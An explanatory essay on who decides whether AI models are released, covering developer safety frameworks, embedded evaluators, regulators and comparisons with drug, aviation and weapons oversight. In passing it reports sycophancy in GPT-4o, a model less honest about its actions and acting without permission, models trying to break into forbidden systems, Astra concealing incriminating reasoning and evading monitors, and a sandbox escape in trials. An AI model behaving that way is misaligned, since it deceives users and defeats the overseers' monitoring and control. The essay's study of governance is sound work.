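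OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. It now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before a wider release.

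One could conclude that OpenAI should have trusted people's judgment over measurements. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thinks that researchers instinctively trust what they can measure, and that with perhaps hundreds of measurements they can easily believe they have measured everything. He quotes Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right."

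But the good results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then ran a trial in which approval was one of the main measurements, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well. The other tests, such as those for mathematics and coding, revealed little about flattery. The testers' unease was therefore almost the only evidence OpenAI had on whether the model flattered users, and even many more favourable scores of the same kind shouldn't have outweighed it.

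One case can't show how often testers' doubts are justified. Lambert observes that models with odd behaviour are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. Suppose five in every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about four of those five but also about 19 of the 95 good ones. If the company blocked all 23 updates that worried testers, it would prevent four bad launches and delay 19 good ones. That would be worthwhile if a bad launch did at least five times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and companies seldom write a detailed account of a launch that caused no trouble.

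OpenAI could find out how well its testers' doubts predict problems by having them record those doubts before every launch and comparing them with what happens afterwards. In April 2025, it could also have delayed the update for a week, asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong, and turned those examples into a test. The delay would have done very little harm, because no user was waiting for the change in personality.

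In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor in alignment tests, according to the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, whom Mowshowitz quotes from The Wall Street Journal. The model was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI gave up a flagship release over the kind of behaviour that had not been enough to block a launch in 2025. The decision was easier than the one over GPT-4o because OpenAI's tests had measured the problem, whereas the only warning about GPT-4o was that some testers felt uneasy.

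## Decisions by developers and by organisations that adopt a system

At the largest AI companies, a few people decide whether to release a new model, following rules that the company writes and can change. An organisation that adopts the model, such as a hospital or an insurer, then decides what to let it do. The people who make these two decisions have different evidence and worry about different failures.

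### Who signs off a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level makes existing kinds of severe harm much more likely, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

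Before a release, OpenAI staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model reaches one of the two levels, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, company leaders from different departments, reads these reports and recommends a release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

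The advisory group has limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it.

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. These two bodies have to approve the report only if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

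| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assembles the evidence | Staff | Internal experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate body, though colleagues comment on the draft |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule or block | Board | Board and Trust, if marginal risk is central to the case |
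| What the company publishes | Tests, results and reasons for each major release, sometimes redacted | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months, and an analysis of any much more capable model it releases |

Google DeepMind also keeps the decision inside the company. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework allows general release of a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate.

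### How the rules changed in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of risk. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

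Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on its competitors. If it has a model that could automate most AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic promises to match them or wait. If a competitor goes ahead without such protections, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it might still pause.

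A later revision, on 29 April, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). In a July revision, Anthropic stopped sending fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, citing security, and now promises them to at least 200 employees. As a result, fewer people can check the public version against the original.

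In May, OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The earlier *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new framework also covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It requires a written explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable and what conditions might make it unacceptable. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for Europe.

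In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and soon afterwards OpenAI began to suspect that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. The 2025 framework gives the advisory group a role in every release that the framework covers, but under the staged safety reviews OpenAI described in November, its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

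### Three decisions to hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, mainly for defensive security work, and withheld it from the public. The decisive evidence was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Yet none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. The log of later changes records no removal of a cyber threshold, so Anthropic seems to have restricted the model although no threshold in its policy required it to.

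Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made that decision. The selected organisations could test the model, and programmers could reproduce the flaws reported to them. METR measured an early version on long software tasks. These checks could confirm that the model was very capable, but not that the restriction was strict enough or that Anthropic had chosen the right organisations.

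OpenAI published more about its decision on GPT-6 Astra. It concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The model later scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). While taking the new test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

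This is strong evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the evidence that OpenAI had contained the danger is weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may have stopped many of the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try.

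Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Alan Chan of GovAI thought the slowdown broadly fitted the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later but initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

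Outsiders could hardly judge whether the safeguards were good enough, because the published framework has no standard for a Critical model. A critique of the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it very unclear how much assurance against misuse would suffice even for High models. OpenAI's leaders had the final say under the framework, and the public account doesn't show how they weighed better refusals against less reliable monitoring.

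OpenAI widened access to advanced cyber capabilities within about two months. On 5 November it gave a few customers it had vetted access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them. It planned to offer the model to everyone approved for the same access tier. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla's assessment is an independent check on the model's ability, but it provides little evidence of how well OpenAI vets its customers.

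OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in alignment tests. Given that comparison, OpenAI could have good grounds for rejecting the model without knowing precisely how often it would misbehave. OpenAI also already had a better-behaved model on the market. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 in November, so the decision probably delayed the company by weeks or months rather than years.

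The head of safety systems explained the decision, but OpenAI doesn't say who made it. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI promises in the framework to publish test results for major deployments, but not for models it holds back. Outsiders therefore have less evidence about the model OpenAI rejected than about the one it released, and can't easily tell whether it applied the same standard to both.

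### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

The developer knows the most about the model. OpenAI could suspect that Astra had seen test material because it knew how Astra was trained. A developer can also read all of a model's written reasoning and measure its internal activity, while an outside evaluator often has access only to its answers. By the time an outsider understood one version well, the developer might have replaced it.

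Developers can also act quickly and fix the problems they find. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra within a day, and had earlier restored the old version of GPT-4o about 24 hours after starting. An outside authority might be able to forbid a release, but it couldn't retrain the model or build a better monitor. If the developer has to pay for the harm its model causes, it has a financial reason to be careful. Giving the decision to someone else could weaken that reason, since the company might then argue that it had only followed instructions.

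Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, discussed "if-then commitments" in a 2024 report. A company making such a commitment states in advance that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, certain protections will be in place. Karnofsky thinks companies should adopt such practices early, before anyone knows exactly which tests or protections are best, and improve them through use. A company that waits for a settled science of AI risk may have no working procedure when a dangerous model arrives. Regulators can later adopt the practices that worked.

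Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. It originally promised full dangerous-capability tests every three months, but found that this schedule encouraged frequent tests over better ones, so it extended the interval to six months. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, an omission that can make a model look weaker than it is. Rules that nobody could revise would have preserved these mistakes. GovAI adds that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

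Revising the promise to pause is harder to defend. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky expects some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He points out that the policy always allowed revisions and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalled that Anthropic employees had nevertheless described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

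Both accounts can be true, since a written policy can contain an exit clause that employees seldom mention. Changing a testing schedule because it produced poor tests uses experience to improve the policy. But withdrawing a promise because keeping it might become expensive removes a constraint that was most valuable when the company would least want to obey it. Karnofsky's argument is therefore strongest for methods of testing and weakest for how much risk a company may impose on others.

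### Why developers may release too much

A developer earns money from a release, while other people may bear much of the harm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales of AI for cyberdefence a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new head of revenue. OpenAI was therefore deciding how widely to release cyber capabilities it also wanted to sell.

Competition strengthens the incentive. Suppose a release brings a benefit B per use, a failure causes a loss L, and the developer pays only a share s of that loss. If it holds back, it also loses M per use to a rival. From the developer's own point of view, release pays when

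p < (B + M)/(sL)

When everyone's losses are counted, the highest acceptable failure rate is B/L. If the developer bears a tenth of the loss and M equals B, it will accept a failure rate 20 times as high. The bias is smaller if customers receive part of the benefit. If they receive half of B, and the rival would take only the developer's half, the developer's threshold is 10 times too high. A developer could be too cautious if customers received nearly all the benefit and it bore most of the loss.

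Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told The Verge that because of the race, "everyone has an incentive to work at breakneck speed". Both companies' rules allow for this pressure. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and remains more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent it, because each of five companies could correctly say that its model adds little to the risk from the other four, even if the combined risk is far too high.

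Defenders of developer control can point to decisions that went against commercial interests. OpenAI shelved a flagship model and paused training in a competitive market. It also accepted new monitoring that requires about 20% extra computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from paying customers even though its policy contained no cyber threshold. Employees are a further check, because Anthropic lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly.

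These examples show that companies sometimes hold back a system despite commercial pressure. How often they give in to it is unclear, because outsiders rarely hear about a launch that a chief executive approved over an advisory group's objections. A company also has a reputational reason to hold back after a public failure like the Hugging Face attack, when customers and politicians are paying attention. It might decide differently when there is less public attention and a rival is about to overtake it.

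Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that competition is a problem they can't solve alone. Anthropic thinks third parties would ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate across the industry. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would hold all leading developers to the same requirement for safeguards, partly so that careful ones don't lose business. If developers think they need common rules to make good decisions under competition, their greater knowledge is a reason for them to produce the evidence, but not for them to decide alone what risk is acceptable.

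### The deployer's decision

An organisation that uses another company's AI system in its own work or product (a deployer) can't treat the developer's release decision as a guarantee of reliability. The *Preparedness Framework* is about harms that could kill thousands of people, so a model could pass a review under it and still give an insurer's customers the wrong answer on one claim in fifty.

Whether a failure rate of one in fifty is acceptable depends on the whole system, including the model's task and any human review. Suppose the insurer uses the model to draft letters about claims, and experienced staff check every draft against the file. A model that is wrong 2% of the time may still save a lot of work. If the insurer lets the same model refuse claims without review, 2% of claimants could receive a wrong decision before anyone notices.

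Developers' safeguards can also affect these two uses differently. OpenAI warns that Astra's monitoring may mistakenly stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A person using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the interface that companies build on stops. That is a nuisance for someone drafting a letter, but an unattended agent might stop after paying 60 claims and before recording them, and a restart could pay them again. OpenAI can't test for this because it doesn't know how the insurer's payment system works, but the insurer can, by deliberately interrupting the agent on a copy of the system.

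A deployer can also run the model in shadow mode, in which it processes real cases while staff continue to make the decisions. An insurer with 400 claims a day would collect 8,000 comparisons in 20 working days. If the model and the staff disagreed on 3% of them, a senior colleague would have to examine 240 claims. She should also check a sample of the claims on which they agreed, since both may make the same mistake.

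Even a month of this gives only limited evidence about rare errors. If the insurer finds no wrong payment above $10,000 in 8,000 claims, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0375%, or about one such payment every seven working days. That may be good enough for drafts that staff will read. If the agent makes payments unattended, the insurer could limit it to claims under $500. The failure rate might stay the same, but the worst single loss would be a twentieth as large, so the insurer could tolerate a failure rate up to 20 times as high for the same expected cost. The developer usually can't make this choice for its customers because it doesn't control their payment limits.

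The best survey evidence on what organisations do comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), which draws on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies. Of the practitioners, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their agents, and 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest difficulty, and most had therefore built systems closer to supervised drafting than to unattended work. The survey predates the models of 2026, and organisations may since have allowed more capable agents to run for longer. It also covers people who build agents, who probably test more than companies that buy a finished product.

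Human evaluation is a sensible choice when few automatic tests fit a company's work, but its value depends on how the company organises it. If ten employees try an agent for an afternoon and like it, the company learns little about rare failures. If they instead score answers to several hundred past cases against a written definition of failure, without knowing which answers came from the agent, the company has a measurement it can repeat whenever the developer changes the model.

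Deployers also lack information that developers have. The insurer can't see how Anthropic or OpenAI trained the model, and it may not be able to read the model's full reasoning or keep an old version running after the developer withdraws it. A small clinic may not have enough cases to measure even a 1% failure rate. It could pool results from similar enough cases with other clinics, or limit the model to drafts that a doctor can check quickly.

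The deployer has a conflict of interest too. An insurer saves money by letting the agent work alone, while a claimant bears the cost of a wrong refusal and may not know that a machine made it. If the insurer counts only the errors that customers appeal, it will underestimate the harm and overestimate how much the agent can be trusted to do alone. It can correct for this by having staff re-examine a random sample of refusals, including unchallenged ones.

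## Outside evaluators, regulators and the power to stop a release

A hospital that distrusts a model can refuse to use it, but that doesn't protect patients at other hospitals or a company that criminals attack with the model's help. Only someone with power over the release could protect them, and at present that power nearly always belongs to the developer.

Outsiders could hold any of four separate powers:

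- To measure is to test a system, or inspect the evidence about it, and reach a finding that the developer can't dictate.
- To set the standard is to fix how much risk is acceptable and what evidence has to show it.
- To approve is to decide whether a release may go ahead, so that the developer has to wait for consent.
- To withdraw is to restrict a system or take it off the market after its release.

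Measuring a model's error rate, setting a standard for release and having the power to stop a release may each be of little use without the others. An evaluator who can only measure may find that a model gets one dose in 100 wrong, but can do no more than publish the figure. An authority that approves releases without measuring anything has to take the developer's word for the error rate. If nobody has set a standard, the evaluator and the authority may agree on the rate and still disagree about whether to release the model.

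### What evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators used to get a few days with a nearly finished model before its release, and many still do. NPR reported in September 2026 that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra but got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

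Suppose six specialists can each check 100 answers a day. In four days they check 2,400, and if they find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.125%. In 20 days they would check 12,000 and could lower the bound to 0.025%. They would also have time to follow up anything that looked odd.

That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The two companies have since interpreted the promise differently.

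Anthropic gave six people from METR office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and METR's other researchers can't see the six evaluators' work.

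Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months, looking for signs that models might work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week assessment of the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal activity, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

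OpenAI sets tighter conditions for outside teams than Anthropic does. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a team and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

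Informal conversations matter because evaluators don't know in advance what they are looking for. An assessor who could read every score but not the staff's messages would probably have missed the testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. Even if Apollo heard of such doubts, it couldn't publish them unless OpenAI formally confirmed them or Apollo could verify them independently. Apollo did win the right to describe these limits publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as an essential part of the agreement. Readers will at least be able to tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to answer the question.

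Redactions can weaken even a very well-informed report. Under an arrangement separate from that of the embedded team, METR spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, especially if the danger is the speed itself. Still, outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's conclusion,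 and the redactions keep them from fully checking METR's. They do have the judgement of a second group of experts, which doesn't profit from the release.

### Who pays, and whether anyone has to listen

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to models and computing. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so evaluators can grow without the companies' money. By contrast, Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group that sells AI services, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

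Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding such work, and adds that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". Anthropic also decides whether to release those models, and no evaluator's finding binds either company.

Findings can still have an effect, within limits. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in May METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version as the review had anticipated. In November, METR assessed the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".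 METR could publish that disagreement but had no power to make Anthropic act as though the threshold had been crossed.

### Government testers

A government laboratory can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that a nonprofit can't obtain, and it doesn't need donations. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network shows how good such testing can be. But the institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and no British law requires a developer to submit a model or wait for the result.

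Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works the same way. In May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that the centre calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not an independent evaluator. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

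An evaluator that is independent of companies can still face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a secondhand account, adds that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and that it has stopped publishing its regular assessments. If that is right, the centre's testing does little for the public.

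In August, the White House also completed a framework for testing models' hacking abilities. The framework is voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration did not make the text public. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result would count as a failure. In October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten practices for preventing and handling incidents with AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices advise organisations to assess the risks before starting a training run, evaluation or deployment, and to begin only when the developer's own leaders are satisfied.

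### What the law allows before a release

The European Union has the strongest powers of any Western authority. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer needs no permission to put a model on the market, though the Commission could warn it before a launch that it expected a breach, and that might well be enough to delay the launch.

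California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models when they release them, and notify the state of serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind the law, which is that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can hold up a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

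New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it with a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases, but the final version largely follows California's SB 53. Illinois has also adopted a law inspired by California's framework, SB 315. Laws of this kind leave the release decision with the developer.

Two other California bills from 2025 deal with outside evaluators. Under SB 813 as introduced, the state would designate private bodies to certify developers that chose to apply. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. These measures could make outside checks more trustworthy, but neither bill as introduced lets an auditor or official veto a release.

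In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to monitor their systems and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor's advice would still be free to release a system. It has had some effect, though, since OpenAI presents its November agreements as partly fulfilling the pledge.

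American authorities can act more forcefully after something has gone wrong. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry. The prospect of a lawsuit may make developers more careful, but it may also lead them to promise less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that companies think carefully before making voluntary commitments and check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

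China has required something close to approval since 2023. Companies that offer generative AI to the public there must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can in practice keep a service off the market. Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. The rule shows that a government can delay AI releases, but it is little evidence that the delay makes models more reliable.

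### Proposals for a referee

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body that would examine the most advanced models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. The laboratories would pay for it, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers at the industry's expense and under government oversight. By September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body.

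FINRA is funded by industry but gets its authority from American law, which obliges most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. An AI standards body that companies could leave at will would have similar expertise but not the same power, and a company would be most tempted to leave when the body was about to reject its model.

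Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, favours an authority modelled on drug regulation. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and a public body would set standards, approve systems and withdraw them. Of the current proposals, this one transfers the most power, and it depends most on whether anyone can specify what a developer would have to prove.

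*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wants laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies, to test one another's models before release. Rivals have expertise that governments lack, and a reason to look hard for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on a small scale in 2025, when they tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. But a rival may also exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor, or go easy on it in the hope of similar treatment. Access to an unreleased model is also valuable to a competitor. Musk's idea would improve measurement if the companies published their methods so that others could repeat the tests. It doesn't settle who decides when a rival reports a failure and the developer disagrees.

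The FRONTIER Act, a more modest proposal with support from both parties in Congress, would require developers of the most advanced models to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI backs it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should also specify how extensive the evaluations must be, because companies now have all the bargaining power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also wants mandatory repairs, and told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without such tools.

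### How other fields decide

American drug companies design, pay for and run the trials of their own products, much as AI developers run their own tests. But they can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The agency usually discusses the design of the main trials beforehand, so a company has to say what will count as success before it knows the results. Afterwards, the agency's staff can reanalyse the data on individual patients and inspect the clinics. This works because the drug sold is the same as the drug tested, and because doctors can often agree on whether a patient has recovered or died. The agency approves a drug for stated uses, though doctors may prescribe it for others.

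AI developers could adopt parts of drug review now. OpenAI registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results. A developer could similarly register its definition of failure with an outside body and give that body the complete transcripts. An authority could also judge a model for one use, such as writing discharge letters, instead of certifying it for everything. Drug review relies on the product staying the same, which is harder to achieve with AI models. A standard drug review takes about ten months, while OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months.

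A regulator that knows too little about an aircraft can approve a dangerous one, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA delegates much of the checking to engineers employed by the manufacturer because it has too few of its own. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but important FAA officials didn't know. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the model for 20 months.

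Delegation worked tolerably in aviation for decades because the industry has detailed written standards and public investigators who establish why aircraft crash. AI has only the beginnings of either safeguard. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators spent a total of six days on site and had so much material to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment" than human researchers. Delegation failed in aviation when information stopped reaching the people who needed it, and an AI evaluator who sees only approved documents and staff could end up like the FAA officials who didn't know about MCAS. METR's wider access at Anthropic reduces that danger, but METR, unlike the FAA, can't stop a release by withholding a certificate.

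In the United States, car makers certify that their own models meet standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The agency doesn't approve new models before they go on sale, but it buys some cars to check and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. This system depends on standards that a laboratory can test, such as stopping distance, and on manufacturers being able to trace owners. An AI developer could withdraw a model from its own servers far faster than a car maker can repair a million brakes, but it can't recall weights that it has published. No agency has written a standard for most of what a language model does. Some states also require their own permits for driverless cars, which is how California could bar Waymo from its freeways within days.

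Weapons testing is perhaps the most useful comparison for a government that buys AI. In 1983 the US Congress created an independent office in the Pentagon to oversee operational tests, in which ordinary soldiers use a weapon under realistic conditions. A major weapon can't go into full production until the office has reported to Congress and the defence secretary on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. Pentagon leaders may still buy a weapon after a bad report, but they do so knowing what the office found. The arrangement works because the government is the customer, controls the test ranges and can refuse to pay. A health service that buys a discharge-letter model has the same leverage if it insists on a trial with its own doctors before signing, but the public has no contract to withhold. The office is also vulnerable to its own superiors. In 2025 the defence secretary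 cut its staff by about half.

The table sets these arrangements beside those for AI.

| Arrangement | Who measures | Who sets the standard | Who approves a release | Who can force a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic | Nobody, under the agreement |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and the assessors | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody, under the agreements |
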